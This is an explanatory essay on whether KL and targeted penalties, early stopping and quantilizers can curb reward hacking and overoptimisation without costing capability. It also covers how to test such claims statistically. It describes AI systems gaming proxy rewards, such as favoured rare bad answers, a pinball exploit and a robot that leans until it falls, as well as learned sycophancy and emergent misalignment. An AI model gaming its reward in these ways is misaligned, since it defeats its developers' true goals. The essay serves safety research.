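# Whether penalising optimisation pressure on an objective can preserve capability

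## Proxies, optimisation pressure and why a penalty should cost something

Developers of AI systems can rarely measure what they want, so they train a system on a score they can measure. A company that wants a helpful assistant may use ratings from paid annotators, and one that wants working software might count the automated tests a program passes. The measurable score is the *proxy objective*, and the goal it stands in for is the *true objective*. A system's *capability* is how well it does tasks as judged by the true objective, whether on the tasks it trained on or on held-out tasks that it did not.

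Much of this training is reinforcement learning. The system produces an answer and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters so that high-reward answers become more likely. For chatbots, the reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

The proxy and the true objective usually agree at first and then diverge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, gives examples such as long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the reward model's output. *Reward hacking* means earning proxy reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Overoptimisation* is the range in which a higher proxy score goes with a lower true score. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting,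 where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised model does improve at what the proxy measures, but the proxy is a flawed measure of the true objective.

One remedy is a *regulariser*, or penalty, which is a term in the training objective that counts against some kind of change or behaviour. But the same optimisation pressure that leads a model to exploits also leads it to good answers, so we would expect reducing that pressure to reduce both. If a penalty removed the harm and left capability intact, that result would need an explanation.

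### Measuring the pressure

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training or selection pushes behaviour towards a higher proxy score. Counting training steps is a poor way to measure it, since one step may change a model a great deal or hardly at all. Researchers more often measure how far the model has moved from the *starting model*, the model as it stood before the training stage in question (also called the reference or base policy). Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) for the trained model's probability. The KL divergence between them is

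D(π‖π₀) = the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over answers y drawn from π.

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two models behave identically. A model that always gives an answer the starting model gave one time in fifty has a divergence of log 50, or about 3.9 nats. As Lambert points out in *Lecture 10*, KL is not a true distance, and this version of it penalises a model for putting probability where the starting model would not. It penalises a model less for abandoning an answer that the starting model often gave.

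Optimisation pressure doesn't require training. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The usual formula for the resulting KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula is close when each output is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice.

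The best-known measurements of overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), also use KL as the measure of optimisation. A stronger scoring model, the *gold reward model*, stands in for the true objective.

### The penalised objective

The most common penalty charges for KL divergence directly. Let J(π) be the model's average proxy score and let λ, zero or greater, be the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

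J(π) − λ·D(π‖π₀).

The exact solution to this problem multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's proxy score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If π\* is this tilted distribution and Z is the rescaling constant, the objective equals λ·log Z − λ·D(π‖π\*). This is largest when π equals π\*, because a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, likens λ to the scale parameter in an economist's logit model of choice. A small λ concentrates the model on the top-scoring answers, and a large one keeps it near where it began. We write s for 1/λ, the pressure left over after the penalty.

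A stronger penalty can never raise the proxy score of an exact maximiser. Take two strengths, λ₁ < λ₂, and let π₁ and π₂ be the models that maximise the two penalised objectives. Each does at least as well on its own objective as the other model does:

J(π₁) − λ₁D(π₁) ≥ J(π₂) − λ₁D(π₂)

J(π₂) − λ₂D(π₂) ≥ J(π₁) − λ₂D(π₁)

Adding the two lines cancels the J terms and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(D(π₁) − D(π₂)) ≥ 0, so the divergence is no larger under the stronger penalty. The first line then gives J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ λ₁(D(π₁) − D(π₂)) ≥ 0.

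The argument holds for any penalty D, not just a KL divergence, so long as the optimiser is exact and both runs choose from the same set of possible models. This is the well-founded part of the expectation that penalties cause some loss, but the proof establishes a loss only in proxy score and does not involve the true score.

### Three answers

A small example shows how the two scores diverge. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question. A is good, B is mediocre, and C is a rare bad answer that the scorer happens to rate highly.

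| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This is not a bad proxy by ordinary standards. Over the answers that the starting model gives, its correlation with true value is 0.88. Tilting the starting probabilities by exp(s × proxy score) gives these averages:

| Pressure s | Penalty λ = 1/s | Average proxy score | Average true value | KL divergence (nats) |
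|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 29 | 0.034 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 121 | 0.0083 | 0.626 | 0.743 | 1.10 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

The proxy value rises throughout the table, as the proof requires. The true value rises to a peak near s = 29, then falls, passing its starting value at about s = 121. Early on, most of the pressure goes into replacing B with A, because A has a much higher proxy value (by 0.14), and this raises the true value too. Once B has nearly gone, the only change left is C replacing A, which raises the proxy slightly (C is ahead by 0.02) but lowers the true value. C starts so rare that it overtakes A only at about s = 160.

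Best-of-n sampling shows the same pattern. Keeping the best of four answers raises the average true value to 0.844, but keeping the best of a hundred lowers it to 0.466.

As s increases, the average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true value and proxy score, taken over the answers the model gives at that moment. More pressure therefore helps while answers with higher proxy scores still tend to be better, and the gains stop when the covariance reaches zero. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives this condition for a softened version of best-of-n, which picks among the n candidates at random but favours high scores. A rise in true reward followed by a fall is common but not guaranteed for every proxy, and the paper also lists cases where true reward rises throughout, falls from the first step,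 or falls and later recovers.

Whether the penalty lowers the true value in this example depends on the baseline. The unpenalised maximiser always gives answer C, which has a true value of 0.4, and a penalty of λ = 0.05 more than doubles that. The result is still 0.043 below the best available answer, which scores 0.9. No setting of λ closes the gap, since the highest true value this penalty can reach is about 0.862.

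### When maximising a proxy must end badly

The numbers above were chosen to produce a decline. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general condition for such a decline. In its model, the world has several attributes and people value all of them, but the proxy covers only some. Resources are limited, so past some point an optimiser can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

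Their first result is that if maximising the proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute further, use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes, and score higher.

That alone need not be a disaster, because the gains might outweigh the losses. The second result gives a condition under which they don't. Suppose that, for every level of true utility, the set of states that are feasible with the available resources and have at least that much utility is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Then maximising any incomplete proxy eventually drives true utility down to any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so the guarantee requires compactness.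 Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical assumptions about how utilities and resource use add up, are enough to ensure compactness.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. If the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, its true utility is 16. Shifting resources evenly towards the proxy attributes raises true utility to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5 units. Continuing until diversity and well-being reach zero lowers it to about 14.1.

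In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth criticises the compactness condition in two opposite ways. He first argues that it is too weak to explain actual failures, because the guarantee depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall, and a high floor can prevent a net loss. In his example, the features are happiness and beauty, and the proxy measures only happiness. If both start at 2 units, fully maximising the proxy leaves no beauty and about 4.25 units of happiness, slightly more than the original total of 4. If both start at 3 units, the same end point is a loss.

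He also thinks compactness is too strong. It excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, even though proxies can fail under such a limit. Squashing an unbounded utility function into a bounded one that ranks all states in the same order violates compactness but doesn't change what the optimiser does.

Neth offers two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds when every truly best state keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy then misses the best state. *Actual Balance* is more demanding. It holds when some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then leaves us worse off than when we started. Actual Balance seems to explain better why people worry about proxies, because the danger it describes is losing something we already have.

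Each condition has its own measure of loss, the first relative to the best achievable state and the second relative to the status quo. In the three-answer example, unlimited optimisation pressure causes a loss of 0.5 relative to answer A and 0.343 relative to the starting model. With λ = 0.05, the first loss falls to 0.043 and the second becomes a gain of 0.114.

All of these results concern the eventual outcome of optimisation. As Neth notes, they do not establish how quickly a proxy fails, so one that must eventually fail may still be worth optimising for a long time. Penalties matter because they can stop optimisation early.

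### Blanket and targeted penalties

A KL penalty is a *blanket penalty* because it applies to all movement away from the starting model, whether towards A or C. A penalty on all high scores, earned or not, would also be a blanket penalty. A *targeted penalty* applies only to behaviour that someone has identified as exploiting the proxy.

In the example, a targeted penalty might subtract 0.1 from the score of answer C. A then has the highest score, 0.62, against 0.54 and 0.48 for the other two, so full maximisation always selects A, the best answer, with a true value of 0.9. Raising the deduction to 1,000 would not change which answer is selected.

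Textbook optimisation uses the same construction. *Lecture 16* (Venkatraman and Lakshmanan, 2013), a set of notes from a Carnegie Mellon course, adds a penalty to the objective that is zero for every permitted solution and positive everywhere else. However strong the penalty becomes, it does not penalise permitted solutions. A KL penalty, by contrast, is zero only at the starting model.

An infinitely strong KL penalty returns the starting model and erases every gain from training. Wherever unpenalised training improves a model, a strong enough KL penalty must therefore leave it less capable than unpenalised training would, and a claim that the penalty doesn't reduce capability can hold only over a range of strengths. In the three-answer example, unlimited pressure leaves the model worse than it started, so even an infinite penalty scores higher, at 0.743 against 0.4. That is a reason to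 distrust the comparison, because a training run that changes nothing hasn't preserved anything that training teaches.

A perfectly targeted penalty has no such limit, but a poorly targeted one can leave the model worse than it started. Suppose the detector cannot tell A from C and subtracts 0.2 from both. B now has the highest score, and full maximisation gives a true value of 0.6, below the starting model's 0.743. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a related difficulty with a robot that must leave every omitted attribute exactly as it found it. Given a suitable proxy, every gain in proxy utility is then a gain in true utility, so overoptimisation cannot occur. But the robot must somehow avoid disturbing a large and partly unknown set of attributes, and because the constraint blocks worthwhile trades as well as harmful ones, it generally doesn't reach the best state. In the recommender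 example it could make no progress, because with diversity and well-being fixed at 7 each, the resource limit leaves no room for more revenue and quality than the service already has.

Developers can compare penalties by varying the strength of each and plotting the best capability reached at each level of misbehaviour, which gives a *trade-off curve*. In this example, misbehaviour is measured by the probability of answer C. Under the KL penalty, the highest true value (0.862) comes with C at 6.7%, more than three times its starting rate. Strengthening the penalty enough to return C to 2% also restores the starting model, which lowers the true value by 0.119. The targeted penalty reaches a true value of 0.9 with C at zero.

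Blanket penalties can help preserve abilities on other tasks, an advantage the example leaves out because it contains only one task. The usual reason for keeping the KL divergence small, given by Beirami and colleagues, is that the starting model's other abilities then largely survive. Gans proves a version of the converse. If two objectives have different best answers, a model trained hard enough on one does worse on the other than a system that keeps all its candidate answers and chooses among them later. He calls this shortfall a "capability tax". This tax comes from the optimisation, and a stronger KL penalty limits it. A penalty may therefore reduce capability on the trained task while preserving it on held-out ones.

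### How a penalty could be free

The least remarkable way for a penalty to avoid a loss is for the unpenalised baseline to be overoptimised already. A developer who compares λ = 0.05 with an unpenalised run that stopped at s = 200 will see true value rise from 0.555 to 0.857. Against an unpenalised run that stopped at s = 29, the same penalty would show a loss of 0.005, and a heavier one of λ = 0.2 would show a loss of 0.073. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) generalises this to reward models that learn from M human or simulated comparisons. Performance grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL budget. Under that law, a penalty reduces performance only once it cuts the KL budget below what the data can support.

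A penalty that applies only to exploits can preserve capability in a stronger sense, because it can match or beat every unpenalised run, including one that stopped at exactly the right moment. This depends on how well the detector separates exploits from real successes. The optimiser must also be able to find a good alternative. If it cannot find the good answer A, suppressing the exploit C only moves it to the worse answer B, and a fall in measured reward would reflect the loss of fake successes along with any loss of real ones.

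The proof covers only exact maximisers, which real training does not find. Training takes noisy steps from limited samples, and runs sometimes collapse. A penalty that steadies training could therefore still leave a model with a higher true score, and even a higher proxy score, than the unpenalised run ever reached. But steadier training need not raise the reward. Lambert reports that in a 2026 recipe for training agents to work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the developers set it to zero.

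## What would show that a penalty costs nothing

To show convincingly that a penalty preserves capability, a developer must show that misbehaviour falls while capability stays at least as high as the best that training without the penalty can reach. An unchanged benchmark score is not enough, because the score would also stay the same if the penalty were too weak to have any effect, or if the benchmark were too easy to reveal a drop in capability.

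Many papers report a different quantity, the *alignment tax*. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model's score on general benchmarks before safety training minus its score afterwards. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) treats alignment and general capability (knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics) as separate axes. People also use the term more loosely for any extra cost of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one.

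Sun and colleagues measure alignment tax against the starting model, which can mislead us about a penalty's effect. Suppose the starting model scores 60% on a test, unpenalised training raises this to 70%, and penalised training raises it to 66%. The tax is −6 points, which makes the penalty look beneficial, but the penalty reduced the gain from training by 4 points. The error can run the other way on a held-out task. If unpenalised training lowers the score from 60% to 52% and penalised training lowers it only to 58%, the tax is 2 points, even though the penalty reduced the loss by 6. Sun and colleagues also note that data curation, optimiser settings and badly calibrated refusals can contribute to the tax, so the penalised and unpenalised runs should differ only in the penalty.

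### False results and how to catch them

The easiest way to make a penalty falsely appear to preserve capability is to set it too low. In the three-answer example, with a penalty of λ = 0.001, the model still gives the bad answer C practically every time, as it does with no penalty. Medical researchers face the same problem in trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass* that careless work makes such a trial easier to pass. If a botched randomisation gives both groups the same mixture of the two drugs, the groups will do equally well even if the new drug is worse.

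The opposite mistake is to stop the model learning. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, point out that a learning rate of zero prevents all the misbehaviour that training could cause. Testing a single penalty strength reveals little, but developers can catch both mistakes by plotting the whole trade-off curve, from a strength of zero to one where capability clearly drops.

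A poor baseline also makes a penalty look better than it is. The baselines should include an unpenalised run stopped early, at the checkpoint with the best true score on a separate set of questions, so that the penalty isn't compared only with an overoptimised run. A developer who tries ten penalty strengths and compares the best with a single unpenalised run gives the penalty ten chances to score well by luck. If luck moves each run's score by a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will beat the average by about 1.5 points even when all ten settings are equally good. The penalised and unpenalised methods therefore need the same tuning effort, and the chosen settings need fresh runs.

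A saturated benchmark can hide a loss of capability. If every version of the model passes 90% of the questions, a 10-point loss on the rest lowers the overall score by only 1 point. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. One check is to score the starting model as well. If it scores about the same as the fully trained model, the benchmark cannot show that a penalty has removed what training added. Harder questions also help, as do tests of abilities outside the trained task, which a penalty might damage unnoticed.

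Capability scores often come from another language model, and if that model shares the proxy's errors, it will count exploits as successes. In the three-answer example, a run with a weak penalty of λ = 0.005 has a proxy score 0.015 higher than an unpenalised run that stops at s = 29, but its true value is 0.307 lower. A judge that agreed with the proxy would give the penalised run a slightly higher score.

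A penalty's effect on capability is better judged with a measure that had no part in training, such as hidden tests or expert graders. Scoring can still go wrong, even when questions have exact answers. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting a final answer from one model's output on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the reported accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If a penalty changes how a model formats its answers, an extraction rule like this could hide a loss of capability or make one appear where there is none.

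Misbehaviour can also shift to situations that nobody tests. Riché and colleagues found this with inoculation prompting, which instructs the model to misbehave during training and drops the instruction afterwards, so that the model has less reason to learn the misbehaviour as a habit. The unwanted trait could return when a prompt negated the original instruction or shared its keywords. Experimenters therefore need to look for misbehaviour with tests they did not use to design the penalty.

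Another safeguard is to train a control model in an environment where the exploit is unavailable, as researchers have done for a coding task. The control's capability indicates how much the training teaches when cheating is impossible. The unpenalised run is a worse baseline here because its score may mix real skill with successful cheating.

These checks apply only to the range the experimenters tested. A short run may not move the model far enough from its starting point for a KL penalty to matter, and a small model may miss exploits that a larger one would find. A penalty that appears to preserve capability in a small experiment needs another test with more optimisation pressure and a larger model.

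Small losses can also accumulate. Schumi and Wittes describe "biocreep", in which each new drug is slightly worse than the last but passes because researchers compare it only with its predecessor. If a developer makes five changes to a training recipe and each lowers the score by 1.5 points, every change can pass a test that tolerates a 2-point loss, and the final model is 7.5 points worse. Comparing each new version with the original recipe avoids this.

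### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equally good and checks whether the data are surprising enough to reject that hypothesis. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, the resulting p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis but never for it. A test with too few questions will fail to reject the hypothesis whether or not it is true.

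If two models each have about 70% accuracy on separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points. If the penalised model scores 2 points lower, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7.7 to +3.7 points. The drop is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of more than 7 points. With this many questions, even a true loss of 4 points would fail to reach significance nearly three times in four.

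A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first declares a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the penalised model is worse by at least that margin. If the whole confidence interval for the difference (penalised minus unpenalised) lies above minus the margin, the test rules out an unacceptable loss. If the interval contains both zero and minus the margin, the result is inconclusive. Axelsson (2025) warns in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that researchers often present such results as support for non-inferiority.

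No finite test can show that a penalty causes exactly zero loss of capability, so "no loss" in practice means a loss smaller than a stated margin. With a margin of 2 points, a confidence interval of −1.5 to −0.3 for the change in score passes the test, even though it shows a real loss.

The margin therefore needs a justification. A common rule in drug research, as Axelsson describes, caps the margin at half the standard treatment's advantage over a placebo, using the low end of the confidence interval for that advantage. The starting model could serve as the placebo here. If we are confident only that unpenalised training gains at least 3 points, the margin should be no more than 1.5. A 2-point margin would allow a penalty that erased more than half of a 3-point gain.

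Language-model research rarely meets this standard. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model, which stores its parameters less precisely to save memory, performs as well as the original. None relied on a numerical margin declared in advance. Claims that a penalty preserves capability have the same form, and I would not expect them to do much better.

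### How many questions and how many runs

Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* use a standard formula for the number of questions per model:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (m − d)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true accuracies, m is the margin, and d is the true loss. For a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing when the assumed loss is correct, z₂ is 0.84. If both models have a true accuracy of 70% and the margin is 2 points, then n = 7.85 × 0.42 / 0.02², or about 8,200 independent questions per model.

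That figure assumes the penalty doesn't lower the score at all. If it lowers the score by 1 point, the test has to distinguish a 1-point loss from a 2-point loss, which takes about 33,000 questions. With only 8,200, such a penalty would pass less than a third of the time.

Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, because only questions on which the models disagree add noise to the measured difference. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two models are equally accurate, the variance of that difference is the disagreement rate divided by the number of questions. Two models with 70% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on 42% of questions, which gives the same variance as testing them on separate questions.

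| Share of questions on which the models disagree | Questions for a 2-point margin | Questions for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 42% (equivalent to separate questions) | 8,240 | 33,000 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 15,700 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 7,850 |

Which row applies depends on how similar the two models are. Among the compressed models that Singh surveyed, the median disagreement with the original was 12%. Two models from separate training runs probably disagree more often. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. That factor would reduce the 8,240 questions above to about 3,800.

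The number rises again when questions are related, because a model that struggles with one chemistry question is more likely to struggle with the next. Kotawala examined the nine score gaps between adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions. When the questions were treated as independent, the benchmark was too small to resolve four of the gaps reliably. Accounting for their grouping into 14 subjects raised this to six. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a version of the non-inferiority test for grouped data.

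Adding more questions only measures the same two models more precisely. A claim about a penalty is about a way of training, which produces a different model with each random seed. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. Two runs of the same recipe will then differ by more than 2 points about 16% of the time. Even with unlimited questions, ruling out a 2-point loss with the same error rate and power takes about six runs with the penalty and six without. If the standard deviation is 2 points, it takes about seventeen of each.

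Random choices much smaller than a full retraining can change a ranking. Singh compared two compression methods that each use a random sample of text to set their parameters. Changing the sample alone reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, notes that when a model picks its words at random, its score can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

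### Trade-off curves in *Selective Generalization*

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) give an example of comparing whole curves in *Selective Generalization*. They wanted a model to learn something from its training data without also picking up unwanted behaviour elsewhere. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so the pressure came from fitting flawed examples instead of from a reward.

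The first experiment used emergent misalignment, the finding that training on narrow bad behaviour can make a model misbehave much more widely. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on harmful medical advice. They wanted it to give bad advice on medical questions and behave well on everything else, as a stand-in for behaviour that is useful in one context and harmful outside it. They plotted the share of misaligned answers to medical questions, which counted as task performance, against the share of aligned answers to general questions. A method with no trade-off would reach the top right corner, where the model has fully learned the task and does not misbehave outside it.

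In the second experiment, a small Gemma model was trained to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation; the proposed answer was never wrong. The model got better at this task and at related arithmetic, but it also became sycophantic, confirming false claims even on questions it could answer correctly when asked directly.

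To limit the damage, the researchers had a small set of examples of good behaviour, less than a quarter the size of the training data. In the medical experiment this was about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In the arithmetic experiment it was corrections of false claims about capital cities. They compared seven ways to use such data:

- mixing the examples into training, with or without extra weight;
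- a KL penalty on the good-behaviour prompts;
- a penalty on changes to the model's internal activations on those prompts;
- gradient projection, which removes the part of each training update that overlaps with the gradient on the good examples;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers;
- Safe LoRA, which restricts weight changes using the difference between the model's versions before and after its original alignment training;
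- O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for the two kinds of data in separate subspaces.

This KL penalty is narrower than the usual kind because it covers only the good-behaviour prompts. The model can change freely on medical questions as long as its answers to the good-behaviour prompts stay the same.

In the medical experiment, mixing in the examples slightly lowered general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment but reduced task performance. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-off curves, but with both methods, settings that kept the model better behaved also left it worse at the task. In the arithmetic experiment, gradient projection had the most favourable result, but its lead is weak evidence because the confidence intervals were wide with six training seeds. The medical results varied little between runs. Azarbal and colleagues concluded that the trade-off was consistent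 across their methods.

I think this is good evidence that all the methods tested lose some capability, but it doesn't establish how much of that loss is unavoidable. Longer training with the KL penalty reduced the trade-off further, which suggests that part of the apparent loss was due to slower learning. A more diverse set of safety examples also worked better than the original 300.

A toy experiment in the same work shows why good behaviour has to be tested on examples other than those used to preserve it. The researchers taught a model a colour rule that applied to several categories of words, then retrained it to reverse the rule for words about positive emotions. Its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples for a single word from another category restored the right answer for that word but usually not for the rest of its category, so a test that used only the added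 word would have missed the damage.

Later work ranked the methods differently. Riché and colleagues ran nine experiments across five model families and found that the KL penalty did worst overall among the existing methods they compared, even though they used the best of three penalty strengths in each experiment. The rankings probably differ because the studies wanted the model to keep different kinds of behaviour. In the medical experiment the wanted behaviour was narrow, so a method that blocks all generalisation does well. Riché and colleagues chose wanted traits that should generalise, such as answering in French after training on French text about extreme sports, and a penalty that blocks generalisation stops these from spreading along with the unwanted traits.

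During training, the paper's own method attaches a frozen add-on that already shows the unwanted trait, then removes it before the model is used. On average, the method's variants gave the best trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell by how much. The variants that kept more of the wanted trait generally suppressed less of the unwanted one.

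## Limiting maximisation in theory: quantilizers, early stopping and the right amount of constraint

A limit on optimisation pressure can come with a proven guarantee if the designer knows something about how the proxy fails. The less the designer knows, the tighter the limit has to be, and the more capability the system is likely to lose.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. Her *quantilizer* starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as a model of what a person might do, ranks the actions by proxy score, and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. If crash-causing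 strategies are very rare among ordinary human actions, a random pick from the top few per cent will seldom be one of them.

Write p(a) for the trusted distribution's probability of action a. The quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions until their trusted probabilities add up to q, then divides each probability by q so that they sum to one. Its own probability Q(a) is therefore never more than p(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the proxy misses, with c(a) zero or greater. Then

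average harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of sampling from the trusted distribution. The proof requires only that harm is never negative, so the bound also holds for harms nobody has thought of.

No method with the same guarantee gets a higher average proxy score than a quantilizer. If the bound has to hold for every possible harm, no action can have a probability above p(a)/q, because all the harm might lie in that one action. A quantilizer gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as this limit permits, which maximises the average score. A limit on KL divergence is looser, because it restricts only an average and can let the probability of a rare action grow by a much larger factor.

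Suppose actions drawn from the trusted distribution have normally distributed proxy scores, and one in a million is a disaster as harmful as losing 10,000 standard deviations of score. The expected harm per action is then 0.01 standard deviations.

| q | Average proxy score (standard deviations) | Highest possible chance of disaster | Guaranteed average after subtracting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.01 |
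| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | −6.6 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 1 in 100 | −96 |

Taking the best of a million draws would raise the average score to about 4.9. But if the disaster has the highest score, that method selects it 63% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 scores about 2.2 standard deviations lower on average, but keeps the chance of selecting the disaster below one in ten thousand.

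Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible harm by ten but adds less to the score than the previous cut. The best guarantee here is about 1.94, at q = 0.026. Finding that value of q requires estimating how much harm the trusted distribution does.

In the three-answer example from earlier, a quantilizer can do slightly better than the KL penalty. With q = 0.51, it drops the mediocre answer B and gives the bad answer C 3.9% of the time. Its average true value is 0.880, compared with 0.862 for the best KL penalty. But 0.51 is a lucky setting, because it cuts exactly between A and B. At q = 0.25 the true value is 0.86, and at any q of 0.02 or less the quantilizer always gives answer C. Even the best setting scores 0.02 less than always giving answer A.

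### When quantilizing beats the alternatives

The bound covers harms that the proxy misses, but not benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) covers both by modelling true performance as the proxy score plus a hidden term that can be positive or negative. The trusted distribution comes from human demonstrations, and Carey assumes that the hidden term averages at least −k over them. This amounts to assuming that people's own behaviour mostly respects anything they leave out of their instructions.

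Which method has the best guarantee then depends on how far the hidden term can go in each direction:

- If it can be arbitrarily bad but never positive, a quantilizer guarantees its average proxy score minus k/q. This is the last column of the table above, with k = 0.01. The result extends to hidden terms with some fixed upper limit.
- If it can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −c, the best guarantee comes from either full maximisation (the highest proxy score minus c) or plain imitation (the demonstrations' average score minus k). No quantilizer in between does better.
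- If it has no limit either way, only imitation has any guarantee.

The second result holds because the demonstrations' good average might depend on a few actions with enormous hidden benefits and middling proxy scores. A quantilizer that drops those actions could be left with a hidden term of −c on everything it keeps, and it would then do better to take the single highest-scoring action. If the hidden term has no lower limit, the quantilizer could lose the benefits and multiply the harms they used to offset. Taylor found the same weakness, and MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

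Carey also applies the argument to systems that maximise a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations. If such a system picks a single action from a very large number, its possible loss has no limit, however heavily the sum weights similarity. A quantilizer avoids this problem because it spreads its choices over many actions.

Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In Mountain Car, where a car has to get out of a valley, the proxy was how far right the car was, and a maximising agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of heading for the finish. For a one-legged hopping robot, the proxy was how far it leaned forward, so the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the agent could score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned by imitating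 only the top-scoring fraction of demonstrations.

The quantilizers beat the maximiser on true performance in all three tasks, but their results against plain imitation were mixed. On the hopper task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger q did not. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The method did best on the hopper, although pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee.

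A shortage of data is one possible reason for the weak results. The hopper had 3,835 demonstrations, so its top 1% contained about 38. Pinball had only 380, so a quantilizer that copies the top tenth learns from 38, while the imitator learns from all 380. Having less data would reduce the quantilizer's capability, and the formal bound does not account for this because it assumes that the quantilizer has the exact trusted distribution.

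### Hard goals and long plans

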